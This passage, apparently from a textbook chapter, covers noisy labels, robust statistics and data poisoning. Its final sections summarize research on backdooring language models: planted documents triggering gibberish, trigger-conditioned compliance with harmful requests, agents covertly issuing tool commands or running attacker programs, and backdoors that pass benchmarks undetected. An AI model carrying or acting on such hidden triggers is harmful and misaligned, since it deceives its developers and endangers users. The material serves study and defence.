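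*Early stopping* means keeping the version of the network from before memorization begins. The usual way to find this version is to test the network after each epoch on a validation set, which is data held back from training. The validation labels may be noisy too, but as long as the flips are uniform, the version with the lowest observed error is still likely to be the best. The network can't have memorized these labels because it wasn't trained on them.

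Not every network needs early stopping. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained networks on 5,600 correctly labelled photographs of cats and dogs and 1,400 of cars randomly labelled "cat" or "dog". Small or shallow networks became worse at telling cats from dogs as they memorized the cars. Larger, deeper networks did best after fitting every random label, and early stopping brought no visible benefit. Results were similar when the random labels were on cats and dogs instead. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová prove that, for a simpler kind of model, training to the end can beat stopping at any earlier point, but they do not explain why deep networks behave this way. The large losses in *Robust Self-Training* may partly reflect its kind of noise, which replaced labels with those of similar classes instead of random ones. It is safer to save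 several versions during training and compare them than to assume either result.

*Sample selection* also uses the order in which networks learn. Early in training, correctly labelled examples usually have lower losses, so the learner trains mainly on low-loss examples. In Co-teaching, two networks train side by side and each picks low-loss examples for the other. However, an unusual example with a correct label may also have a high loss, so selection might discard the office's only letter from the tax authority as a labelling error.

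### Results with human errors

Researchers often test these methods by flipping labels at random, which is convenient but doesn't resemble the mistakes people make. CIFAR-10N is more realistic because its labels come from paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Its images are from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. According to *LARP* (2025), the first label submitted was wrong for 17.23% of the images, and the errors did not follow a simple uniform pattern. *Pre-train to Gain* (2025) reports an error rate of about 10% in one set of labels and about 40% in another, which deliberately uses a wrong label whenever any of an image's workers gave one.

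In the experiments of *ε-Softmax* (2025), a form of loss correction that applies the estimated flip rates to the network's predictions helped only a little. Compared with ordinary training, it raised accuracy from 77.69% to 79.79% with these pessimistic labels and from 85.02% to 86.88% with the first submitted labels, but it did slightly worse with the second submitted labels. Each figure comes from the epoch with the best test accuracy, so it leaves out most of the damage from late memorization.

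Medical images have proved harder. In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested ten methods on seven datasets, including retinal photographs and chest X-rays. Performance fell substantially when the noise was heavy or came from real clinical labelling, so a method's success on artificially flipped labels is weak evidence that it will work on a hospital's own labels. Sample selection worked less well when class sizes were uneven, which is a serious weakness if the small class is a rare disease. Ma and colleagues note that sample-selection methods also typically need to know the noise rate in advance.

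### Wrong labels in test sets

The datasets that researchers use to compare models also contain many errors.

| Test set | Task | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Recognize handwritten digits | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Classify small photographs | 0.8% |
| QuickDraw | Recognize sketches | 10.12% |
| ImageNet (validation set) | Sort photographs into 1,000 classes | about 12% |
| BIRD Mini-Dev | Turn questions into database queries | 52.8% |
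| Spider 2.0-Snow | Turn questions into database queries | 62.8% |

*Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets* (2026) reports the MNIST and QuickDraw figures, which are the lowest and highest from an audit of ten datasets. The CIFAR-10 figure is from Guo's *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), and the ImageNet figure is from *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* by Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026). Jin and Zhu examined the last two in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026), counting ambiguous questions as well as wrong answers as errors. The rates depend on what counts as an error. Guo reports that two separate relabellings of ImageNet agree on whether the original label was right for only 86% of the images.

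Uniform errors in test labels would not change the expected ranking of models. The original audit, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), found that correcting the errors did not change how models ranked on the full test sets. Later work has found changes in ranking. On ImageNet's original labels, Volkov and colleagues measured 87.07% accuracy for EfficientNetV2, which was trained on ImageNet labels, and 86.74% for SigLIP2-g, which was trained on images paired with text. On the corrected labels, SigLIP2-g leads by 88.99% to 88.23%. Part of the change may come from the scoring, since the corrected labels allow several correct answers for one image. Models trained on ImageNet labels generally gained less from the correction, perhaps because they had learned some of the dataset's labelling patterns.

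The changes were much larger for database queries. Jin and Zhu corrected 100 BIRD questions and retested 16 systems, some of which moved by as many as nine places in the ranking. CHESS rose from seventh to first as its accuracy went from 62% to 81%. With only 100 questions, a few answers can separate neighbouring systems, so the exact new order is uncertain. But someone choosing from the old ranking could easily have passed over the best system.

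Some test sets contain a high share of label errors because of how their examples were chosen. To make a test harder, developers often keep only the examples that current models get wrong, but a model also appears to fail when the label is wrong. Guo found that 66 classifiers all missed the same 1,892 ImageNet images. Of those whose labels could be judged, 61% were mislabelled, compared with 11.1% of the whole set, counted the same way. Human checking may prevent this buildup of errors. Guo estimates that about 10% of the labels are wrong in ImageNet-A, where people picked out clear images after the models had failed on them.

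Language-model benchmarks have similar problems. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found errors copied from older benchmarks into newer ones, and questions with no single best answer. Flawed questions may still be usable for training, where errors can average out over many examples, but in a test each one directly raises or lowers a model's score.

### Malicious labels and a poisoning budget

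ERM needs no more data under malicious label noise than under random flips, so the formula above covers both. Diochnos credits this theorem to Sloan. It assumes that the set of rules is finite and includes a perfect one, that the messages are genuine, and that η has a known upper limit below one half.

The assumption of a perfect rule is essential, and neither of the office's rules meets it. In 1,000 messages, the spelling rule makes 50 mistakes and the sender rule makes 80. Suppose the two rules never err on the same message and the adversary gets a chance to flip a random 20% of the labels. It flips only those on messages that the sender rule gets wrong, about 16. The spelling rule now has 66 disagreements and the sender rule 64, so ERM chooses the worse rule. If 20% of all the labels had been flipped at random, the spelling rule would have kept its lead on average, with about 230 disagreements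 to 248.

Even when a perfect rule is available, ERM can fail if the adversary can choose which labels to change, as in the attack on the invoices. In Diochnos's version, every message has n yes-or-no features, all combinations are equally common, and the correct label depends only on how many features are "yes". For each count, ERM therefore predicts the majority label among the training messages with that count. Suppose the user will accept an error rate of just under 10% and the adversary can change 6% of the labels. The adversary picks counts that together cover slightly more than 10% of messages and flips just over half of the labels at each. ERM then gets every message with those counts wrong. The attack works if n is at least about 1,600, so that no single count is very common, and if the sample is large enough.

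With enough data, most labels at each count would still be correct even if 40% were flipped at random. The poisoned filter is still right on nearly 90% of messages, but it misses the user's target, and collecting more data under the same 6% poisoning budget only makes the attack more reliable.

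## Estimating when some of the data are arbitrary

Unlike a wrong spam label, which can only be the opposite label, a wrong number can have any value. If a faulty server reports a few of an office's incoming messages as a million times too large, the average message size becomes useless. Robust statistical methods keep an estimate close to the truth as long as only a limited share of the data is bad, no matter how large the errors are or who or what caused them.

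### The mean, the median and methods in between

Suppose that clean points follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but 5% of the data sit at 100. This is Huber contamination with ε = 0.05. The mean of all the data is 0.05 × 100 = 5, which is higher than almost any clean point. The median moves only to about 0.066. All the bad points lie above it, so the lower half of the data consists of clean points. That half contains 0.5/0.95, or 52.6%, of the clean points, and 52.6% of the clean distribution lies below 0.066. If the bad points moved from 100 to a million, the mean would rise to 50,000 and the median would not change.

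One common way to handle outliers is to delete every point more than three standard deviations from the mean, then average the rest. But outliers also distort the mean and standard deviation that this rule relies on, as the textbook section *Robust estimators* explains. Suppose 10% of the points are at 100 and the rest are clustered around 0. The mean is then about 10 and the standard deviation is just over 30, so the bad points are slightly less than three standard deviations from the mean and the rule keeps them all. Moving them further out wouldn't make the rule delete them, because the standard deviation would grow too.

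A *trimmed mean* avoids this problem by sorting the data and discarding a fixed share from each end. Trimming 5% from each end removes every point at 100 along with the lowest clean points, and the mean of the rest is about 0.11.

Peter Huber, in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1964, reprinted in 1992), kept all the points but limited their influence. The mean is the value with the lowest total squared distance to the data, so a point at 100 pulls on it a hundred times as hard as a point at 1. Huber's loss grows with the square of the distance t only up to a cutoff k, and in a straight line after that:

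loss = t²/2 if |t| < k, and k|t| − k²/2 otherwise

No point can then pull harder than k. A very small k gives the median, and a very large one gives the mean. Values in between make better use of clean data than the median does. On clean normal data, the median needs about 57% more points than the mean for the same precision, while Huber's estimator with k = 1.5 needs only about 4% more. Blanchet and colleagues report Huber's proof that this type of estimator has the lowest worst-case variance when a normal distribution is contaminated. The proof assumes symmetric contamination, so it doesn't cover bad points that are all at 100.

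An estimator's *breakdown point* is the smallest share of the data that an adversary must corrupt to move the estimate arbitrarily far. Davies and Gather (2005) trace the idea to Hampel's work in 1968 and 1971. One bad point among n can move the mean arbitrarily far, so the mean's breakdown point is 1/n. A trimmed mean that discards 5% of the data from each end has a breakdown point of about 5%. In *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, Huber (1984) proved that the breakdown point is one half for a family of estimators in which a point's pull never weakens with distance but stays below a fixed limit. The estimator from 1964 belongs to this family.

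| Estimator (true value 0) | 5% of data at 100 | 20% at 100 | 40% at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 20 | 40 |
| Trimmed mean, 5% off each end | 0.11 | 16.8 | 39.0 |
| Huber's estimator, k = 1.5 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 1.31 |
| Median | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.97 |

An estimator can have a high breakdown point and still be inaccurate. With 40% of the data at 100, the median has not broken down, but it is off by almost a full standard deviation.

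### An error that more data cannot remove

An adversary can make two different truths produce the same contaminated data, as in Kearns and Li's proof about malicious noise. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) shows this with two bell curves whose means differ slightly. Whichever curve the clean data follow, the adversary adds points where the other one is higher. At 5% corruption, this works for means up to about 0.13 apart, so any estimate must be off by at least half of that, about 0.066, in one of the two cases. The median's error in the example was also 0.066, so with unlimited data no other method has a smaller worst-case error.

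The unavoidable error is larger when rare values contribute a lot to the true mean. For example, if 5% of clean points equal 4.6 and the rest equal 0, the standard deviation is about 1 and the mean is 0.23. An adversary who can replace 5% of the data can change every 4.6 to 0, and the data then no longer show that the true mean was above 0. If all we know about the clean data is that their standard deviation is at most σ, the unavoidable error is therefore of order σ√ε, compared with order ε for normal data.

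Every guarantee for a robust estimator depends on an assumption about how much the rare values matter. For example, an insurer should not set premiums from a robust average of past claims, because that average gives little weight to the few very large claims that could bankrupt the insurer.

### Why the median fails in many dimensions

A spam filter may describe each message by 10,000 features. Suppose that each feature follows a standard normal distribution in clean mail, and that the learner estimates the centre of the clean data by taking the median of each feature separately. Someone who corrupts 5% of the messages can raise all 10,000 medians by 0.066, which puts the estimated centre √(10,000 × 0.066²), or 6.6, away from the true one. This error is very large because clean messages have a standard deviation of only 1 in any one direction, so a bell curve around the estimated centre would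 hardly overlap with the true one. With d features and a fraction ε of the messages corrupted, the error is of order ε√d.

The bad messages don't have to look unusual. Suppose that every feature of every bad message equals 1, an ordinary value for a standard normal feature. Each bad message is then √10,000 = 100 away from the true centre, but nearly every clean message is about as far away, because small deviations in thousands of features add up. Checking single features or overall distances would catch nothing. The plain mean is off by 5 in this case, so taking medians gives a worse estimate than the mean. The *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, is off by about 5.3.

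John Tukey's version of the median solves the problem by choosing the point deepest in the data, so that any plane through it leaves as large a share of the points as possible on each side. For normal data, its error stays of order ε however many features there are. But finding this point means considering every direction at once, which is NP-hard, and the known shortcuts get worse as the number of features grows. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) contrasts this difficulty with the one-dimensional case, where robust estimators are also quick to compute.

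### Filtering along the direction of excess variance

In 2016, two groups found fast methods that avoid most or all of this growth in error. The error of Lai, Rao and Vempala's method grows very slowly with the number of features. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) gives methods whose error does not grow with the number of features for several kinds of data, including normally distributed data.

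Their method doesn't try to find every bad point, because bad points in random directions mostly cancel out and do little harm to the mean. To move it far, many bad points must lie in the same direction, which also increases the variance in that direction. If a share ε of the points shifts the mean by δ, those points must lie δ/ε away on average, so they add at least ε × (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance. At 5% corruption, shifting the mean by 1 takes an average distance of 20, which adds at least 20 to a variance that should be 1. *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2022) says many robust algorithms start from the fact that a slight change to well-behaved data can't move the mean much without noticeably changing the variance.

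The filter works as follows:

1. Discard any point so far from the others that it can't plausibly be clean.
2. Compute the mean of the remaining points and find the direction in which their variance is largest. This direction is the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix.
3. If that variance is close enough to 1, stop and return the mean.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the mean along that direction. Find a cutoff beyond which there are several times as many points as a normal distribution would put there.
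5. Remove the points beyond the cutoff and go back to step 2.

In the example where every feature of the bad messages equals 1, the filter finds the direction in which all the features rise together. Along this direction, clean messages follow a standard normal distribution and bad messages sit at 100, just as in the one-dimensional example. The variance is about 476, compared with 1 for clean messages alone, and step 4 can easily separate the two groups. The filter repeats these steps because an opponent can spread bad points over several directions.

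The cutoff usually removes some clean points too. In the version that Diakonikolas and Kane describe, at least two thirds of the removed points are bad, so each round leaves a cleaner sample. Other versions reduce the weight of extreme points, or remove points at random with a probability that rises with their squared distance along the chosen direction. These versions also work for clean data with heavier tails, where a fixed cutoff may not give the best result. In tests that Diakonikolas and Kane report, random removal usually needed only a few rounds on real datasets with planted outliers. Reweighting can need as many rounds as there are bad points.

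### What the filter guarantees

For normal data with known variances and correlations, Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that the error is, with high probability, at most a constant times ε√log(1/ε). This holds even if the adversary sees the whole sample before replacing points, as under nasty noise. At 5% corruption, the expression is about 0.087. The theorem doesn't specify the constant, so the actual limit may be several times higher, but it doesn't depend on the number of features.

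The size of the error follows from step 3. The filter has to tolerate an excess variance of order ε log(1/ε), or about 0.15, because an adversary who removes clean points can change the variance by about that much. Bad points that add 0.15 to the variance can shift the mean by √(0.05 × 0.15), or about 0.087. If the adversary can only add points, a more elaborate filter reduces the error to order ε. When the adversary can also remove points, Diakonikolas and Kane report that any improvement would take impractically long for a broad class of algorithms.

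The guarantee requires on the order of d/ε² examples. For 10,000 features and 5% corruption, that is about 4 million before constants and logarithmic factors. The user must also know the variance of the clean data, or the comparison in step 3 is meaningless. Estimating unknown variances and correlations robustly takes on the order of d²/ε² examples, or 40 billion here. A user who knows only that the standard deviation is at most σ in every direction can still get an error of order σ√ε. *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* (2020) gives stronger guarantees for this setting and calls iterative filtering "very simple and practical".

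All these results require the clean data to be *stable*, meaning that removing any ε share of the points would change the mean by at most δ and the variance in any direction by at most δ²/ε. Normally distributed data meet this condition if the sample is large enough, but real data may not. If 3% of an office's mail comes from a branch that writes in another language, those messages all differ from the rest in a similar direction and increase the variance along it. The filter may well delete them as if they were an attack.

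The corruption rate does not have to be known exactly. Diakonikolas and colleagues suggest running the method with several guesses of the rate and using a separate part of the data to choose among the results.

Filtering can also help to train models. Training usually involves repeatedly averaging the parameter changes computed from individual examples. Diakonikolas and Kane describe how a robust mean can replace that average in many learning problems. The guarantee then depends on whether the changes computed from clean examples are stable, which is hard to establish for a large neural network.

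### Bad data among the good

All these methods reduce the influence of points that stand out, so they can't do much about bad points that lie among the good ones. A few such points do little harm. If the 5% of points at 100 in the first example had been at 1 instead, the mean would have moved by only 0.05. The error can be serious when such points make up a large share of the data.

Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Robust-by-Design Distributional Learning from Contaminated Samples*, tested this on concrete. Their models learned to predict the strength of concrete after 28 days of curing from the mix of ingredients. The training data also contained samples that had cured for seven days or less, and the models weren't told the curing time. Young concrete is weaker, but its ingredients are the same and its strength is within the plausible range. At 60% contamination, the errors on clean test samples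 were:

| Training method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Squared loss, no protection | 0.76 |
| Huber's loss | 0.77 |
| Tukey's biweight | 0.95 |
| Correction with audited samples | 0.58 |

Huber's loss and Tukey's biweight both limit an example's influence according to its *residual*, the gap between the predicted and actual values. Huber's loss made no real difference, because the young samples had only moderate residuals. Tukey's biweight did worse than no protection. It gives no weight to examples with very large residuals, but the young samples inflated the scale that determines which residuals count as large.

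The correction in the last row needs an automatic score that estimates how likely each example is to be genuine, and someone to check a random subset of the examples, in this test 20% of the training data. For example, suppose the scores for 10,000 messages add up to 6,000 genuine ones. If a check of 500 random messages shows that the scores are too high by 0.1 on average, the corrected estimate is 5,000. Gligić and Farahi apply the same kind of correction to the sums of similarities they use to compare a model's output with the data. Poor scores make these sums less precise but don't bias them, provided that the checked examples are a random sample and the checks are right. The method then divides the sums by estimated counts of genuine examples, which can bias the resulting averages, but this bias vanishes as the number of checked examples grows.

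The table compares a method that uses audited samples with methods that don't, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from the correction. A simulated line-fitting test gives a better idea. Over 200 runs, the average error in the fitted line was 1.449 with squared loss, 0.888 with Huber's loss and 0.733 with Tukey's biweight. The uncorrected method, which compares whole distributions instead of judging examples one by one, had an error of 0.259 without audited examples. Training on the audited examples alone gave 0.169, and the corrected method gave 0.110. But the uncorrected method failed on the concrete data, with an error of about 0.98, worse than any in the table. In image-generation tests, the corrected method beat training on audited images alone at contamination rates up to 50%, but at very high rates the audited images alone did about as well. Gligić and Farahi studied only one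 contaminating source at a time and did not test high-dimensional data systematically.

Someone who suspects this kind of contamination should therefore audit a random sample of the data before trying a different loss function. The audited examples can serve as a training set on their own, and they can also be used to estimate how much of the remaining data is bad.

### When most of the data are bad

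Once bad points outnumber good ones, it is hard to tell which are which, even when they lie far apart. Suppose 30% of the points cluster around 0, 30% around 50 and 30% around 100, with the rest spread widely. If we know only that at least 30% of the data are clean, any of the three clusters could be the clean one. More data would not help, because an opponent can give the false clusters exactly the same shape as the true one.

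The learner can still narrow down the possibilities. *List-decodable learning*, which Chaudhuri and colleagues credit to Balcan and co-authors, produces a list of candidate answers and guarantees that at least one is close to the truth. In this example, the list would be 0, 50 and 100. The list can be short because at most three separate clusters can each contain 30% of the data.

Choosing from the list takes outside information. A few points from a trusted set would be enough here, since they would all lie near one of the three candidates. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that when methods combine a small trusted set with mostly corrupted data, their error typically depends on the share of clean data, and extra clean examples don't usually reduce it. The concrete test at 60% contamination also needed outside information, because most samples were young concrete and only the audit could show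 that the minority was the group that mattered.

### Accurate on average, wrong on one input

An estimate can be close to the truth and still give a badly wrong answer for an input that an opponent chooses. Suppose a filter multiplies each of a message's 10,000 features by a weight and adds up the results to get a spam score. Robust training has brought the weights within a distance of 0.1 of their ideal values. For a typical clean message, the errors in the weights mostly cancel and the score is off by about 0.1. But an opponent who knows the errors can write a message whose features are proportional to them. Even if that message is no farther from the centre than a typical one, at a distance of 100, its score will be off by 0.1 × 100 = 10.

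Average error rates have the same weakness. If an office receives a million messages a year, 50 of them from one supplier, a filter that blocks all 50 has an error rate only 0.005 percentage points higher than one that accepts them. No realistic limit on the average error would rule out such a filter. A backdoor can be even harder to notice, because its trigger may never appear in clean mail, so the model's error rate on that mail can be exactly the same as without the attack.

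## What poisoning can achieve with few examples

Installing a backdoor can take very little poisoned data. In the largest published experiments, 250 planted documents were enough to give a language model a simple backdoor, regardless of how much clean text it also trained on. Making a model worse overall takes far more poisoned data, because clean data dilutes that kind of damage.

### Three aims

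NIST distinguishes three kinds of poisoning by what the attacker wants. *Availability poisoning* makes the whole model worse, as in the attack that made SpamBayes useless. *Targeted poisoning* changes the model's answers on chosen inputs, such as one supplier's invoices. *Backdoor poisoning* makes the model misbehave on any input that contains the attacker's trigger.

Ordinary accuracy tests reliably detect only availability poisoning. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compared flipped labels with backdoors in models that classify small images of digits and clothes. Flipping labels visibly lowered accuracy. The backdoors worked on 97% to 100% of images containing the trigger, but accuracy on clean digits never changed by more than 1.2 percentage points. The largest drop on clean images of clothes was 3.3 points, in a model with 20% of its training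 data poisoned.

A backdoor can also get stronger without affecting the test score. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) planted up to 50 examples in the training data of an adapter, a small add-on that changes how a language model behaves. With 19 planted examples the backdoor worked about half the time, and with 23 it worked more than 90% of the time. Average accuracy on clean inputs stayed between 94.5% and 96.8% throughout.

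Targeted poisoning noticeably lowers test accuracy only if its targets are common in the test set. Invoices might be common enough, but one small supplier's messages would not be.

### Poison with correct labels

In a *clean-label* attack, the attacker doesn't control the labels of the poisoned examples. This is the reverse of malicious label noise, where the attacker can change only the labels. A clean-label attack could target a company that collects photographs from the public but has its own staff label them.

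Correctly labelled examples can still poison a model. Suppose a spammer fills spam with phrases from ordinary invoices. Staff rightly mark these messages as spam, and the filter learns that invoice phrases are a sign of spam. Rechecking the labels won't reveal the attack, because they are all correct.

In a clean-label backdoor attack, the attacker might add a small mark to some photographs of cats, which the staff label "cat". If the model learns to associate the mark with cats, it may later classify a marked dog as a cat. But the model can usually recognize the cats without the mark, so learning the mark does little to improve its predictions during training. This may be why such attacks often need many poisoned examples. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reports that two clean-label attacks succeeded only 48% and 2% of the time when a tenth of the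 target class was poisoned, so its main tests poisoned half of that class.

The restriction doesn't apply when a language model learns from raw text. During *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word). The correct answer is the token that comes next in the text, so anyone who writes a document also writes its "labels".

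### 250 documents, whatever the size of the model

Earlier work on pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiments below. If attackers needed a fixed percentage, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The researchers trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard amount, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data and ran every combination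 three times, for a total of 72 models.

The planted documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This behaviour does little harm, but researchers can measure it during pretraining, before a model has learned to follow instructions. Souly and colleagues measured it by *perplexity*, which is higher when text is less predictable. They compared each model's output with and without the trigger, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

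The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Training on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model did not protect the largest one. The backdoor also tended to appear after a similar number of poisoned documents in models of different sizes.

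A second set of experiments tested a different behaviour, switching from English to German after the trigger. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. The attack needed more of them when many were in the same training batch, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

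### Fine-tuning and further clean training

Developers then *fine-tune* a pretrained model on a much smaller set of examples to make it helpful and safe. Souly and colleagues poisoned the fine-tuning data so that Llama 3.1 8B would answer harmful requests when they contained a trigger and refuse them otherwise. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

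They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo and the switch to German. With datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time. Based on a curve they fitted to these results, a dataset 100 times larger requires only about five more poisoned examples. The training settings mattered more. In one test, lowering the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, raised the number required from 20 to 90.

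Benchmarks did not expose the backdoors. A poisoned Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the original on all eight standard tests. The fine-tuned Llama model's accuracy fell from 95% to 75% on one set of science questions, but fine-tuning without any poison reduced it to 50%, so the drop would have given a developer no reason to suspect poisoning.

Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors, though at very different speeds. In Pythia, the switch to German faded slowly over more than 1,700 further training steps, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. In Llama, when all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success close to zero. Training on examples that directly corrected the planted behaviour worked much faster. After 100 examples of German questions answered in English, the backdoor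 in GPT-3.5 Turbo worked less than 30% of the time. But such examples are harder to create when nobody knows what the attacker planted.

### What it takes to plant other behaviours

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that producing gibberish is very different from secretly sending out a user's data, and that the largest model tested was much smaller than the leading ones. Souly and colleagues did not determine whether complex behaviours need more examples, but later work suggests that they often do.

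*SilentCall* (2026) tested a backdoor that makes an AI agent issue a hidden command to one of its software tools. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. But no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when they made up nearly half the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. Clean examples kept the model from misbehaving when the trigger was absent.

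| Planted behaviour | Stage | Poisoned examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassify inputs with a trigger (*Token-Level Generalization*) | Fine-tuning | 23 for over 90% success |
| Switch to German (Souly and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | 50 to 90 for over 80% success |
| Produce gibberish (Souly and colleagues) | Pretraining | 250 succeed, 100 fail |
| Issue a hidden tool command (*SilentCall*) | Fine-tuning | About 1,000 for at least 90% success |

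These experiments used different models and training settings, so complexity may not explain all of the differences. *PoisonForge* (2026) gives more direct evidence by keeping the number of poisoned examples at ten and varying what they teach. Longer planted answers were harder to teach. Models picked up categories such as years easily: after seeing seven different years in the poison, they produced 39 on average, most of which were not in the poison. They generalized much less well with people's names, which are far more varied.

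Poisoned pretraining data can also teach an agent to download and run an attacker's program. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then turned them into agents using only clean data. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt and counted the attack as successful if it worked at least once. In the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary kind of file path and on 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters. The agents almost never ran the program without the trigger, and their benchmark scores matched those of clean models.

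The 0.1% share corresponds to roughly 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues planted 2,500, ten times as many as the gibberish backdoor needed, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts. That figure comes from a single training run, but it suggests that 250 documents would be too few for a dependable backdoor of this kind. Even such a low success rate worries security specialists, because an attacker with many potential victims may need only one success. All the models trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of documents from that of their share.

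Planted opinions seem to survive clean fine-tuning less well than backdoors do. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) taught models to favour one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the attacker's choice 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After clean fine-tuning, the gap shrank from 19 percentage points to less than 3. Larger models lost more of the effect than small ones, whereas the backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted were stronger in larger models. Fine-tuning may affect opinions more than backdoors because it includes many ordinary questions but no triggers.

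### How general quality falls

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied how poison affects a model beyond its response to the trigger. They trained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text mixed with poison, which contained a trigger and either gibberish or an unexpected switch to French. They then compared the models' perplexity on clean text with that of matching models trained without poison.

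The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, approximately followed a power law in the poison rate ε:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Doubling the poison doubles the damage if the exponent a is 1 and quadruples it if a is 2. The measured values of a were not whole numbers, and both a and C changed with the size of the model and the length of training.

This is surprising because smooth theory predicts a square. Consider a model with a single parameter θ, whose loss is θ²/2 on clean data and (θ − 1)²/2 on poison. Clean training would choose θ = 0. Training on the mixture minimizes:

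(1 − ε) × θ²/2 + ε × (θ − 1)²/2

The minimum is at θ = ε, where the loss on clean data is ε²/2. This loss is 0.00005 at 1% poison and 0.0002 at 2%, four times as much. The poison moves the parameter by an amount proportional to ε, but the clean loss is flat at its minimum, so a small move raises the loss very little. Halder and colleagues prove that the same thing generally happens in models with many parameters, as long as the losses are smooth enough and the clean loss has a well-defined minimum.

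To explain the fractional exponents, they look at data in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. As with Huber's cutoff k, limiting the influence of extreme examples reduces the harm from poison but also discards some useful information. If the cutoff is τ, the lost information causes an error proportional to τ^(−β), and the poison causes one proportional to ε × τ^γ, where β and γ depend on the data. The best cutoff keeps the two errors in balance, so τ must grow as ε shrinks. The combined error is then proportional to ε^(β/(β + γ)), and squaring it gives the damage:

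a = 2β / (β + γ)

For example, a is 4/3 when β = 2 and γ = 1. Halder and colleagues suggest that training length acts as the cutoff in a language model, because a model learns some weak patterns only after long training. They prove the result for a simplified model and present the link to real language models as a hypothesis.

### When the number matters and when the share does

A trigger usually appears in no clean examples, so none of them offset what the model learns about it from the poisoned ones. Suppose a spammer plants 250 messages that contain an invented word, all labelled "legitimate". Every training message with that word then has the spammer's label, whether the filter trains on 10,000 other messages or 10 million. If the spammer instead chooses "invoice", which appears in a tenth of ordinary mail, the planted messages make up 20% of the messages containing that word in the smaller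 dataset but only 0.025% in the larger one.

*The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) turns this idea into a theorem. It assumes that each poisoned example independently shifts the model by a limited amount, and that the average shift is towards the attacker's answer. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the backdoor fails then falls exponentially with the number of poisoned examples. The loss of accuracy on clean data is proportional to their share of the training data. Independence is a strong assumption for a neural network, because each update depends on those before it.

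The number of examples may also matter more than their share in targeted poisoning. Graf and colleagues set the share of poison, but they trained every model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the number of poisoned tokens can be calculated. A model with 65 million parameters and 0.01% poison trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens, and its preference for the attacker's company rose by 9.5 percentage points. A model with 709 million parameters and 0.001% poison trained on about 284,000, and its preference rose by 11.1 points. With ten times as much poison, the increases were 18.6 and 17.6 points, respectively. These results are from before fine-tuning, and the comparison is rough because the models differ in size as well as in their data.

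General quality depends on how the model performs across all its data, so the share of poisoned data should be what matters. The evidence for this is mostly theoretical, because Halder and colleagues did not vary the share while keeping the number of poisoned tokens fixed. Their theory also has an exception. When each feature has few clean examples, a single poisoned example can outweigh them all, and low poison rates can do much more damage than they would with plentiful data.

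A developer who adds clean text should therefore expect to dilute general damage but not a backdoor. A small loss of quality also doesn't show that a training set is safe. At a share of 0.00016%, even damage proportional to the share would be about two parts in a million if C were about 1, which no ordinary benchmark could detect.

### Getting text into a training set

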